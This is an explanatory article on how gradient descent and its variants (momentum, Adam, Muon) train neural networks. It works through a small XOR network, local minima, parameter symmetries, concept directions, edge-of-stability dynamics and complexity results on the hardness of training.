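# Gradient descent, global optima and the concepts that neural networks learn

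## What a network searches for when it learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text coded as numbers, and computes an output. The weights determine which output it computes for each input. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed in 1847 for minimising functions in general.

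Gradient descent searches for weights that reduce a network's error, using only the slope of the error at the current weights. It is not generally guaranteed to find the best possible weights, and often many different settings do equally well. During training, the network also forms internal patterns of activity from which an observer can identify concepts, and the path of the search helps determine which patterns form.

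*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reduces a deep learning system to four components: the form of the function, the data, an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule together with its starting weights. All four can be inspected. The paper attributes the difficulty of understanding the system to the complex ways they interact. Some of that complexity already appears in a network small enough to write out in a few lines.

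### A network with nine weights

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, two intermediate or "hidden" units h₁ and h₂, and one output f:

h₁ = ReLU(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)

f(x) = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + c

ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The constants b₁, b₂ and c, called biases, also count as weights. The network therefore has nine weights, and θ stands for all of them.

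The task is "exclusive or", XOR for short: the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. That gives four training examples. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on them, here the average squared error:

L(θ) = ¼ Σ (f(x) − y)²

where y is the wanted output and the sum runs over the four examples. A loss of zero means a perfect fit. Two solutions will be useful. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) derives one of them, network A, with f = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and notes that it is one of infinitely many. Network B computes f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

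| Input | Wanted output | Hidden activity (h₁, h₂) in A | Hidden activity (h₁, h₂) in B | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase:

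∇L(θ) = (∂L/∂θ₁, …, ∂L/∂θ₉)

Suppose training has produced the same hidden units as network A, but output weights of 0.5 instead of 1. The outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the loss is 0.125. The slope for a₁ is −0.25, so raising a₁ by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.025; the actual drop is 0.0225. The output bias c has the steepest of the nine slopes, −0.5, so a downhill step raises c more than any other parameter, even though c is zero in network A. The gradient describes only how the loss changes near the current weights, so it doesn't indicate where a good solution lies.

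Some procedures maximise a score S, and others minimise a loss. The two problems are equivalent, because whatever makes S largest makes −S smallest. In classification, for example, the network outputs probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct labels. Minimising this loss therefore maximises that probability.

### Minima, saddle points and convexity

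A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero, ∇L(θ₀) = 0. Gradient descent has no direction to move in there. Several kinds of place fit the description, and *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives the standard definitions of the minima among them. The point θ₀ is a local minimum if some distance ε > 0 exists such that

L(θ₀) ≤ L(θ) for every θ closer to θ₀ than ε,

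and a global minimum if L(θ₀) ≤ L(θ) for every θ whatever. Networks A and B both sit at global minima, since a squared error cannot fall below zero.

The nine-weight network also has local minima that are not global. One example has all four weights from the inputs at zero, both hidden biases at −1 and the output bias at 0.5. Both hidden units are then off for every input, so the output is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. Any small change to the weights leaves the hidden units off, so only the output bias affects the loss, and 0.5 is already its best value. If gradient descent reaches this point, it therefore stays there.

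A saddle point is a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. An even smaller network shows one: a single input fixed at 1, one hidden weight w, one output weight a, no ReLU, and a wanted output of 1. Its loss is

L(w, a) = (aw − 1)²

At w = a = 0, both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. Raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, so this is a saddle point. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes saddle points as the main hurdle to reaching even a local minimum because gradient descent stalls near them, although they do not trap it as a local minimum does.

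None of this would matter much if the loss were convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph:

L(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ tL(θ) + (1 − t)L(θ′) for every t between 0 and 1.

Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so moving downhill is enough to find one. The XOR loss is not convex, because it rises above zero on the straight line between two solutions that both have zero loss. One solution is network A, and the other is a copy of A with its two hidden units swapped. Halfway between them, the weights into the hidden units cancel to zero, the output is 0 for every input, and the loss is 0.5.

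Even at this size the search often fails. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 copies of the nine-weight network on XOR from different random starting weights, with −1 and 1 as input values and cross-entropy as the loss. After ten million steps, 296 had brought the loss below 10⁻¹². The count alone does not show whether the other 704 sat in local minima, near saddle points or on long gentle slopes. (Strictly, cross-entropy has no global minimum here: once a network classifies all four points correctly, scaling up its output lowers the loss for ever without reaching zero.)

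### Representations and concept directions

The hidden activities in the table are each network's representations of its inputs. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. With n hidden units, it is a point in an n-dimensional activity space. Hidden units help with XOR because no straight line separates the inputs whose correct output is 1 from those whose correct output is 0. In the table, network A moves (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, and network B does the same with (0, 1) and (1, 0). After either move, a straight line can separate the two groups. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) illustrates this by plotting the four points before and after the hidden layer.

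In a large network the activity space has thousands of dimensions, and researchers look for directions in it that correspond to concepts. Grammatical and social gender is the classic case. Language models turn words into vectors, and in some of them the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman":

vector("queen") ≈ vector("king") + v

The vector v is a concept direction. To measure how strongly the concept is present in an input x, one projects the hidden activity h(x) onto a direction d:

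s(x) = d · h(x) = d₁h₁(x) + d₂h₂(x) + … + dₙhₙ(x)

The last step of the nine-weight network has this form. The concept "the inputs differ" lies along d = (1, 1) in network A and along d = (1, −2) in network B.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes two common ways to find a direction in a trained model. One takes the differences between pairs that vary in a single respect, such as "men" and "women". The other fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the hidden activity, and uses the probe's weights as the direction. A direction that works for measuring a concept may also work for steering, which means adding v to the activity to push the model's output towards the concept.

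Experiments support this picture to varying degrees. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. The choice of concept also matters. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes classified stones as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy at one of the middle layers. Some concepts have a different shape, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in at least two language models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a concept direction has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and set of test inputs. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of general claims about what networks represent.

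### One loss, many representations

Networks A and B show that a perfect fit to the four examples doesn't determine a network's representation. They compute different functions that agree on those examples, but the representation can differ even between networks that compute the same function for every possible input.

Swapping the two hidden units of network B, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. The concept direction, however, changes from (1, −2) to (−2, 1). Multiplying the weights and bias going into the second hidden unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 also leaves the output the same, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive number α. A whole layer can be rescaled against the next in the same way. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack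 Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as any change of the weights that preserves the function exactly. Swapping works with every activation function, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling needs one like ReLU and fails for smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh.

The swap is fairly harmless because it relabels the axes of the activity space and leaves all distances and angles between representations unchanged. Rescaling a single unit can change both. In network B, the input (0, 1) has the hidden activity (1, 0) and the input (1, 1) has (2, 1). The cosine of the angle between these activities, a common measure of similarity, is 0.89. After the tenfold rescaling, the second activity is (2, 10) and the cosine is 0.20. An observer who compared only the hidden activities would conclude that the network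 now treated the two inputs as far less alike, even though its behaviour had not changed on any input.

Different training runs do reach such alternatives. After discounting swaps and rescalings, Theiss and colleagues sorted their 296 successful networks into six types. Of these networks, 83 share network A's arrangement of hidden units and 34 share network B's. The six types form two families, one sensitive to the difference between the inputs and the other to their sum, and the similarities among the four inputs in one family are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. Extra hidden units further weaken the link between a network's function and its similarity pattern. Theiss and colleagues could make a network's similarity pattern more like that of the opposite family, without altering the network's function, by adding a unit from that family with an output weight of zero and then duplicating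 and rescaling it.

These last constructions show which weights are possible, but gradient descent may never reach most of them. Theiss and colleagues also prove that an additional selection rule can remove the ambiguity. Among all the settings that compute the same function as one of the six solutions, those with the smallest sum of squared weights share a single similarity pattern. So a low loss alone does not determine the representation, though it might if the search also has a built-in preference among solutions.

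The training loss also doesn't determine how a network behaves on new inputs. Given the input (0.75, 0.5), network A returns 0.25 and network B returns 0.75, and the four examples don't favour either answer. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) reports that training networks of this shape produced two such functions, and that most successful runs produced the same one. Both networks can be wrong outside the range of the examples. If the rule behind the data is "exactly one input exceeds one half", the right answer for (3, 1) is 0, but network A returns 2. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) attributes such failures to the way a ReLU network solves XOR, by joining two separate regions into one stripe. A global minimum of the training loss therefore gives the best possible fit to the training data, but not necessarily the best behaviour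 on new data.

### Searching over weights and searching over inputs

Training holds the data fixed and varies the weights. The same machinery also runs the other way round. Once training has ended, one can hold the weights fixed, pick a hidden unit or a concept direction, and vary the input until the response is as strong as possible:

training: find the θ that minimises L(θ), with the data fixed

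activation maximisation: find the x that maximises s(x) = d · h(x), with the weights fixed

Both searches follow a gradient, the first with respect to the weights and the second with respect to the input, and both use only local information. In network A, the score for "the inputs differ" is the distance between x₁ and x₂. If the inputs are limited to the range from 0 to 1, a search that starts at (0.6, 0.5) climbs to (1, 0), and one that starts at (0.5, 0.6) climbs to (0, 1). Both end points have the maximum score of 1. Without that limit, the score has no maximum; for example, (100, 0) scores 100.

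In Network B, by contrast, the score for the same concept reaches its maximum of 1 wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1, including at (0.5, 0.5). So even when a network has zero training loss, a search for the input that best fits "the inputs differ" can return two equal numbers.

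## How gradient descent and its variants take a step

The nine-weight network is small enough that we can work through one training step by hand. We start from the earlier half-trained state, with the hidden units of network A and output weights of 0.5.

The step begins with the forward pass, which computes the four outputs (0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) and the loss (0.125).

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, then applies the chain rule from calculus, working from the loss back towards the inputs. For the input (0, 1), the output is 0.5 too low, and the slope of the loss with respect to that output is −0.25. The output weight a₁ multiplies a hidden activity of 1, so its slope is also −0.25. The hidden activity h₁ is multiplied by a₁ = 0.5, so its slope is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125. The weight w₁₂ multiplies an input of 1, so it has the same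 slope as h₁. The second hidden unit is off for this input, so the slopes for its incoming weights are zero. Adding the slopes from all four examples gives the whole gradient.

| Weights | Slope | Before the step | After a step with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| c | −0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| w₁₂, w₂₁ | −0.125 | 1 | 1.0125 |
| b₁, b₂ | −0.125 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| w₁₁, w₂₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 |

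Estimating the slope for each weight by nudging the weights one at a time would take one forward pass per weight. Backpropagation computes all the slopes with only a few times the computation of a single forward pass. Without it, training a network with billions of weights would be infeasible.

The last column comes from the update rule

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where the learning rate η, or step size, sets how far the weights move. After the step the outputs are 0.063, 0.588, 0.588 and 0.076, and the loss has dropped to 0.087. The first and last outputs were exactly right before and are now slightly wrong, because the step raised c for every input in order to help two of them.

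### What the descent lemma guarantees

If the slope of the loss were constant, this step would have lowered the loss by η‖∇L‖² = 0.1 × 0.4375, or about 0.044. The actual drop was 0.038. The difference comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the way. The descent lemma bounds how much curvature can reduce the drop.

Suppose the curvature of the loss is at most K in every direction, everywhere. Then for any change v of the weights,

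L(θ + v) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · v + (K/2)‖v‖²

Putting in the gradient step, v = −η∇L(θ), gives the lemma:

L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The bracket is positive whenever K is below 2/η, and then every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. With η = 1/K, the drop is at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K). The loss cannot fall below its lowest possible value L_min, so the drops cannot go on being large, and at least one of the first T steps must start from a point where

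‖∇L‖² ≤ 2K(L(θ₀) − L_min)/T

If K is 10 and the loss starts 1 above its minimum, then within 10,000 steps gradient descent must reach a point where the gradient has length 0.045 or less.

That is the whole guarantee. A small gradient is compatible with a global minimum, a poor local minimum, a saddle point or a long gentle slope, and the lemma does not distinguish them. The XOR network with both hidden units switched off, stuck at a loss of 0.25, satisfies it perfectly. (ReLU networks don't strictly meet the lemma's condition in the first place, since their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on.)

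### Two starting points, two minima

A function of one variable shows how much the starting point matters:

f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.5x

Its slope is 4x³ − 4x + 0.5 and its curvature is 12x² − 4. It has a local minimum at x ≈ 0.93, where f ≈ −0.52, and the global minimum at x ≈ −1.06, where f ≈ −1.51. A local maximum at x ≈ 0.13 separates the two minima.

With a step size of 0.05, a search starting at x = 2, where the slope is 24.5, moves first to 0.775. This overshoots the nearer minimum, and the search then moves slowly back through 0.812 and 0.842 towards 0.93, where it stays. From x = −2, the first steps go to −0.825, −0.903 and −0.961, and the search ends near −1.06. This is the global minimum, but the slopes along the way did not show that it was lower than the other minimum.

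Starting further up the wrong side of the ridge can even help. At x = 2.4 the slope is 46.2, so the first step lands at 0.09, just across the ridge, and later steps descend to the global minimum. A start at 2.2 lands at 0.49 and ends in the worse valley. The outcome depends on the step size as well as the starting point, because a finite step can cross a ridge that descent with infinitely small steps never would.

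### The stability limit

Close to a minimum x* with curvature S, the slope is approximately S(x − x*). One step of gradient descent therefore gives

x_new − x* ≈ (1 − ηS)(x − x*)

The distance to the minimum shrinks if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means

S < 2/η

Above this limit, each step goes past the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

With η = 0.05 the curvature limit is 40, and both minima are well within it. With η = 0.25 the limit falls to 8. The shallower minimum has a curvature of about 6.4 and remains stable, but the deeper one, at about 9.4, becomes unstable, and the distance from it grows by a factor of roughly 1.36 per step. A search that starts at −1.05, very close to the global minimum, moves away from it and ends up alternating indefinitely between about −0.77 and −1.21.

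The function is about −1.23 at one end of the jump and −1.39 at the other, both far below the −0.52 of the stable minimum, so the larger step size does not necessarily favour the worse solution. The limit determines only where gradient descent can settle, not which values it can reach. Even when a stable minimum exists, gradient descent can diverge if it starts too far away. From x = 2, the first step of size 0.25 lands at −4.1 and the second at about 62, and the values grow rapidly in magnitude from there.

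With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each principal direction of curvature. The largest of these curvatures is the sharpness, again written S. Gradient descent near a minimum is stable only if S is below 2/η.

### Training at the edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that, contrary to expectation, successful training usually leaves the region where the sharpness is below 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows a typical run in detail. The network is a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It trains on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and every step uses all the training examples. The learning rate η is 0.01, so the sharpness limit is 200.

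At first the sharpness climbs steadily as the loss falls. It reaches 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then begin to bounce along the sharpest direction in growing swings, as the stability calculation predicts, and the loss rises. Then the sharpness suddenly drops below 200 and the swings shrink, although the calculation predicts that they should grow without end. The cycle then repeats. For the rest of training the sharpness hovers around 2/η, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The descent lemma is of no use there because its condition on the curvature repeatedly fails. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises in the first place.

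Alex Damian and colleagues explained the sudden drop in 2023, and a model with two weights shows how it works. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a loss that, without one cubic term, is

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ε(x + y)

with a small positive ε. Its graph is a valley along the line x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, so the walls get steeper as y increases, and the floor slopes gently down in the same direction. One step of gradient descent changes the two weights as follows:

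x ← (1 − ηy)x + ηε

y ← y + η(ε − ½x²)

While x is tiny, y rises by about ηε per step and the valley narrows. Once y passes 2/η, the factor 1 − ηy is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude with each step. When ½x² exceeds ε, the second line becomes negative and y starts to fall. It keeps falling until it is back below 2/η, where x shrinks and y can rise again. This bouncing limits the sharpness, even though the update has no explicit term for it, because the downhill direction from a point high on the valley walls leads to where the valley is wider. The quartic example has no second variable along which to reach a wider region, so its search jumps forever.

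The missing cubic term determines whether these cycles die out. Berthier calculates that they fade if the term's coefficient is large enough and otherwise grow until they saturate. In neural networks, they seem to fade as long as only one direction is at the limit, though it is not yet known why.

### Central flows

Following every bounce is hopeless in a real network, especially once several directions reach the limit together and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead describe the average path. Write the current weights as θ̄ + xu, where θ̄ is the centre of the bouncing, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement. Expanding the gradient around the centre gives

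∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The second term causes the bouncing. It changes sign with x and averages out to zero. The third contains x², so it does not cancel, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The standard theory of gradient descent stops one term too early to include it. Averaging over the bounces leaves a smooth path, the central flow:

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

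Here σ² stands for the average of x². While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the path simply follows the gradient. At the limit, if following the gradient would push the sharpness higher, σ² takes the one value that holds it in place:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖²

In the two-weight model, the sharpness is y and this formula gives σ² = 2ε. At that value, the upward creep and the downward push on y cancel.

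The loss along the central flow never rises, even though the loss of the real run does. The two differ on average by about σ²/η because the real run oscillates. The flow also descends more slowly than a path that follows the gradient alone, because it leaves out any part of the descent that would raise the sharpness. The learning rate sets both the speed of travel and, through the limit of 2/η on sharpness, which regions the path may enter. Doubling it halves the permitted sharpness, so two runs that start from the same weights but use different learning rates can end at different solutions. Whether the flatter solution also does better on new data is a separate question.

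The formula has no free constants to fit, so it is unusually easy to test. Cohen and colleagues ran the real optimiser and the central flow from the same starting weights on six kinds of network, three for images and three for sequences. Over the long run, the central flow stayed close to the real optimiser in weight space, far closer than a path that followed the gradient alone. The flow also gave the right average loss and size for the bounces, which look erratic in the raw data.

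The flow matched training less closely with large learning rates, after big spikes, and with cross-entropy in place of squared error. Units with a kink, such as ReLU, also often spoiled the match. Simulating the flow takes so much computation that all the networks were small. The derivation covers only training that uses every example at every step. Other experiments have found the same oscillations in much larger networks, so network size is probably the least worrying of these limits.

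A deeper gap is that the derivation doesn't explain why the sharpness stays at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues observe that it does and choose σ² to keep it there. Three papers from 2026 work on this question.

Berthier looks for a setting in which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He splits the loss into a steep valley and a gentle slope of size ε, as in the two-weight model, and lets ε shrink to zero. The motion then separates into three speeds: the bounce at every step, the rise and fall of the sharpness over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. The slow drift is the central flow. His calculation matches terms of equal size but doesn't bound the terms it leaves out, so he presents the result as a well-supported conjecture. It also assumes that the drift stays within the stability limit, and he gives an example where it doesn't. Without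 the −εx term in the two-weight loss, x shrinks almost to nothing before y reaches 2/η, which leaves almost nothing to amplify. The sharpness then climbs far past the stability limit, and the eventual correction is so large that the run diverges. He suspects that some small disturbance across the valley is always necessary, and such disturbances are common in real training.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, drops the assumption. His model has three coupled equations, for the centre of the bouncing, its direction and its size x, and the last of them is

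dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The bounces grow above the limit and shrink below it, and the return of the sharpness to 2/η comes out as a result.

Regis and Chewi (2026) found in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* that the central flow is the average of a finer model, rod flow, which treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a moving rod. They tested this on a network with two directions at the limit. A normalised distance between the bounces in the two models, where 0 means identical, was 0.69 for a single step of rod flow and 0.06 after averaging over 250 steps.

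The finer models are not clearly better at predicting where training goes. Berthier judges them similar to the central flow or slightly better, since they reproduce the cycles but often get their size or timing wrong. Regis and Chewi report a larger gain for their revised rod flow. On two of three networks it stayed three to four times closer to the real run than the next-best model, but on the third the central flow was slightly closer. All these models became less accurate as more directions reached the limit. In one run the error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached it and doubled with the third. None of the papers proves that its model stays close to gradient descent in a real network.

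### Stochastic gradient descent and momentum

So far every step has used the whole training set. With trillions of words of training text that is out of the question, and stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples B instead:

g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in B

θ ← θ − ηg

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i alone. In the half-trained XOR network, the slope for c is −1 on each of the two examples with wrong outputs and 0 on the other two. A batch of one therefore gives a slope of either −1 or 0, which averages to the true slope of −0.5 over random draws. Because of this noise, even a perfectly tuned step can raise the full loss. Cohen and colleagues note that runs with small batches show similar edge-of-stability behaviour, with a stronger pull towards low curvature, but no one has extended the central flow to such runs.

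Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

θ ← θ − ηm

A typical β is 0.9, which averages over roughly the last ten steps. (Many programs leave out the factor 1 − β, which only rescales η.) The average preserves slopes that keep the same sign, while alternating slopes mostly cancel. If the gradient flips sign at every step, the average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the gradient's size, or one nineteenth. The stability limit rises by a factor of 19, from 2/η to 38/η. In the quartic example with η = 0.25, momentum raises the limit from 8 to 152, so the search can settle at the global minimum.

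### Adam and Muon

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and works on each weight separately:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + δ)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. After t steps, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. On the first step, the fraction is almost exactly +1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero slope. In the XOR network, gradient descent moves c four times as far as w₁₂ because the slope for c is four times as steep, whereas Adam moves both by η. Later, Adam moves a weight in large steps if its gradients are consistent and in small steps if they fluctuate.

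Adam has its own edge of stability, which depends on the sharpness after dividing out Adam's scaling of each weight. In Regis and Chewi's full-batch runs on three small networks, this adjusted sharpness settled around 38/η, the same limit as for momentum.

Cohen and colleagues studied RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that the pull towards low sharpness speeds it up, whereas the same pull slows plain gradient descent. RMSProp can take larger steps on flatter ground. When they removed the pull from its central flow, the path ran into sharper regions, the steps shrank, and the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp therefore adapts to the curvature around it and also affects the curvature it encounters later.

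Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix W and not as a list of separate numbers. It averages the gradient matrices with momentum and then equalises the result. Any matrix M factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the change along each of them. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1:

M ← μM + G

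W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Here G is the gradient for W and μ plays the role of β. Computing the factors exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Adam usually still updates the biases, input embeddings and output layer.

A small example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose the first gradient of a 2 × 2 weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gradient has strength 3 along the direction (1, 1) and strength 1 along (1, −1).

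| Method | Shape of the first step | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | rows (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | rows (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam evens out the four entries, which removes the weaker direction. Muon keeps both directions and gives them equal weight. This difference can affect which representations form.

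Large language models have long usually been trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2025, Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5. It is hard to establish how widely each method is used in 2026, because the developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish which optimiser they use.

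## Why reaching a global minimum cannot be guaranteed

Trying every setting of the weights would be the surest way to find a global minimum, but it would take too long. If a network has 100 weights, each with the same ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ settings. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Ten values per weight is also such a coarse grid that even the best setting on it might be poor.

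Many settings of the weights share the lowest loss, but too few to make random guessing practical. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the output, as in the XOR network, so a layer of m different units has m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings. For 20 units that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If each unit has three incoming weights, a bias and an output weight, the network has 100 weights. A grid with ten values per weight that contains one perfect setting also contains all its reorderings, but a random guess would hit one of them only about once in 4 × 10⁸¹ tries.

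As with XOR, the point halfway between two solutions that differ only by swapping two units is usually not a solution, because both units have the same weights there, the average of their original weights. The loss of larger networks is therefore not convex either.

Without convexity, moving downhill is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum. Complexity theory also gives reasons to doubt that a better method could find one quickly.

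### A three-unit network that is hard to train

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast method can check a proposed solution whenever the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this has not been proved.

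Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain three-unit network can fit its training examples perfectly. The network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and −1 otherwise.

The proof starts from set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given some items and a list of groups of those items, the problem is to decide whether the items can be divided between two boxes so that no group lies entirely in one box. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution puts item 2 in box A and items 1 and 3 in box B.

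Blum and Rivest turn every such puzzle into a training set whose examples have one input per item. The all-zero example has the label +, as does the example for each group, which has 1s at that group's items. Each example with a single 1 has the label −. A solution to the puzzle gives weights that fit these examples. Each box becomes a hidden unit with weight −1 for the items in the box, weight n for the others and a threshold of −½. The output unit gives + only if both hidden units do.

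| Input | Label | Sum in unit A: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | Sum in unit B: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | Both above −½? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | + | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | − | 3 | −1 | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | − | −1 | 3 | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | − | 3 | −1 | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | + | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | + | 2 | 2 | yes |

Conversely, any perfect fit of this form solves the puzzle. Each single-item input has the label −, so at least one hidden unit must output −1 for it, and the item goes into that unit's box. If a whole group landed in the same box, each of its items alone would bring that unit's sum down to the threshold or below. The threshold is negative because the all-zero input has the label +, so the items together would bring the sum at least as low, and the unit would also output −1 for the group's input. But that input has the label +, so the fit would not be perfect. Blum and Rivest add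 three inputs and six examples to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in some other way.

A fast training method for this tiny network would therefore give a fast way to solve set splitting, and with it every problem in NP. Accepting a rougher fit doesn't always help. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier proof by Stephen Judd that, for a class of less regular networks, the problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. Using ReLU units doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) lists later results of this kind, including proofs that training even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard.

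All these results concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, every training method is slow on some training sets, but those sets may look nothing like the photographs or text people train networks on. The difficulty can also disappear when the network changes. Blum and Rivest describe a variant, also NP-complete to train, whose output unit computes the XOR of the two hidden units. A single threshold unit can fit any examples that this variant can fit, provided it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, finds the weights of that single unit in polynomial time.

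### Solutions that no grid contains

NP is a poor match for problems whose unknowns are real numbers. A solution to an NP problem must be short enough to write down and check, but an exact weight may have infinitely many digits. The class ∃ℝ, short for "existential theory of the reals", allows such solutions. It contains every problem that a fast algorithm can translate into the question of whether any real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients.

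∃ℝ includes all of NP, because logical puzzles translate easily into equations. For example, "p or not q or r" becomes "p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1" (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*). Most researchers expect ∃ℝ to be strictly larger than NP, though this too is unproven. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

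Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU or other nonlinearity. They start with systems of equations of the form x + y = z or x · y = 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is already ∃ℝ-complete. Training examples can encode both forms. A linear unit with weights x, y and z fits the input (1, 1, −1) with target output 0 only if x + y = z. The two-weight network from earlier, with loss (aw − 1)², has zero loss only if a · w = 1. In the full construction, weights stand for the unknowns, and the network fits its data perfectly only if all the equations hold.

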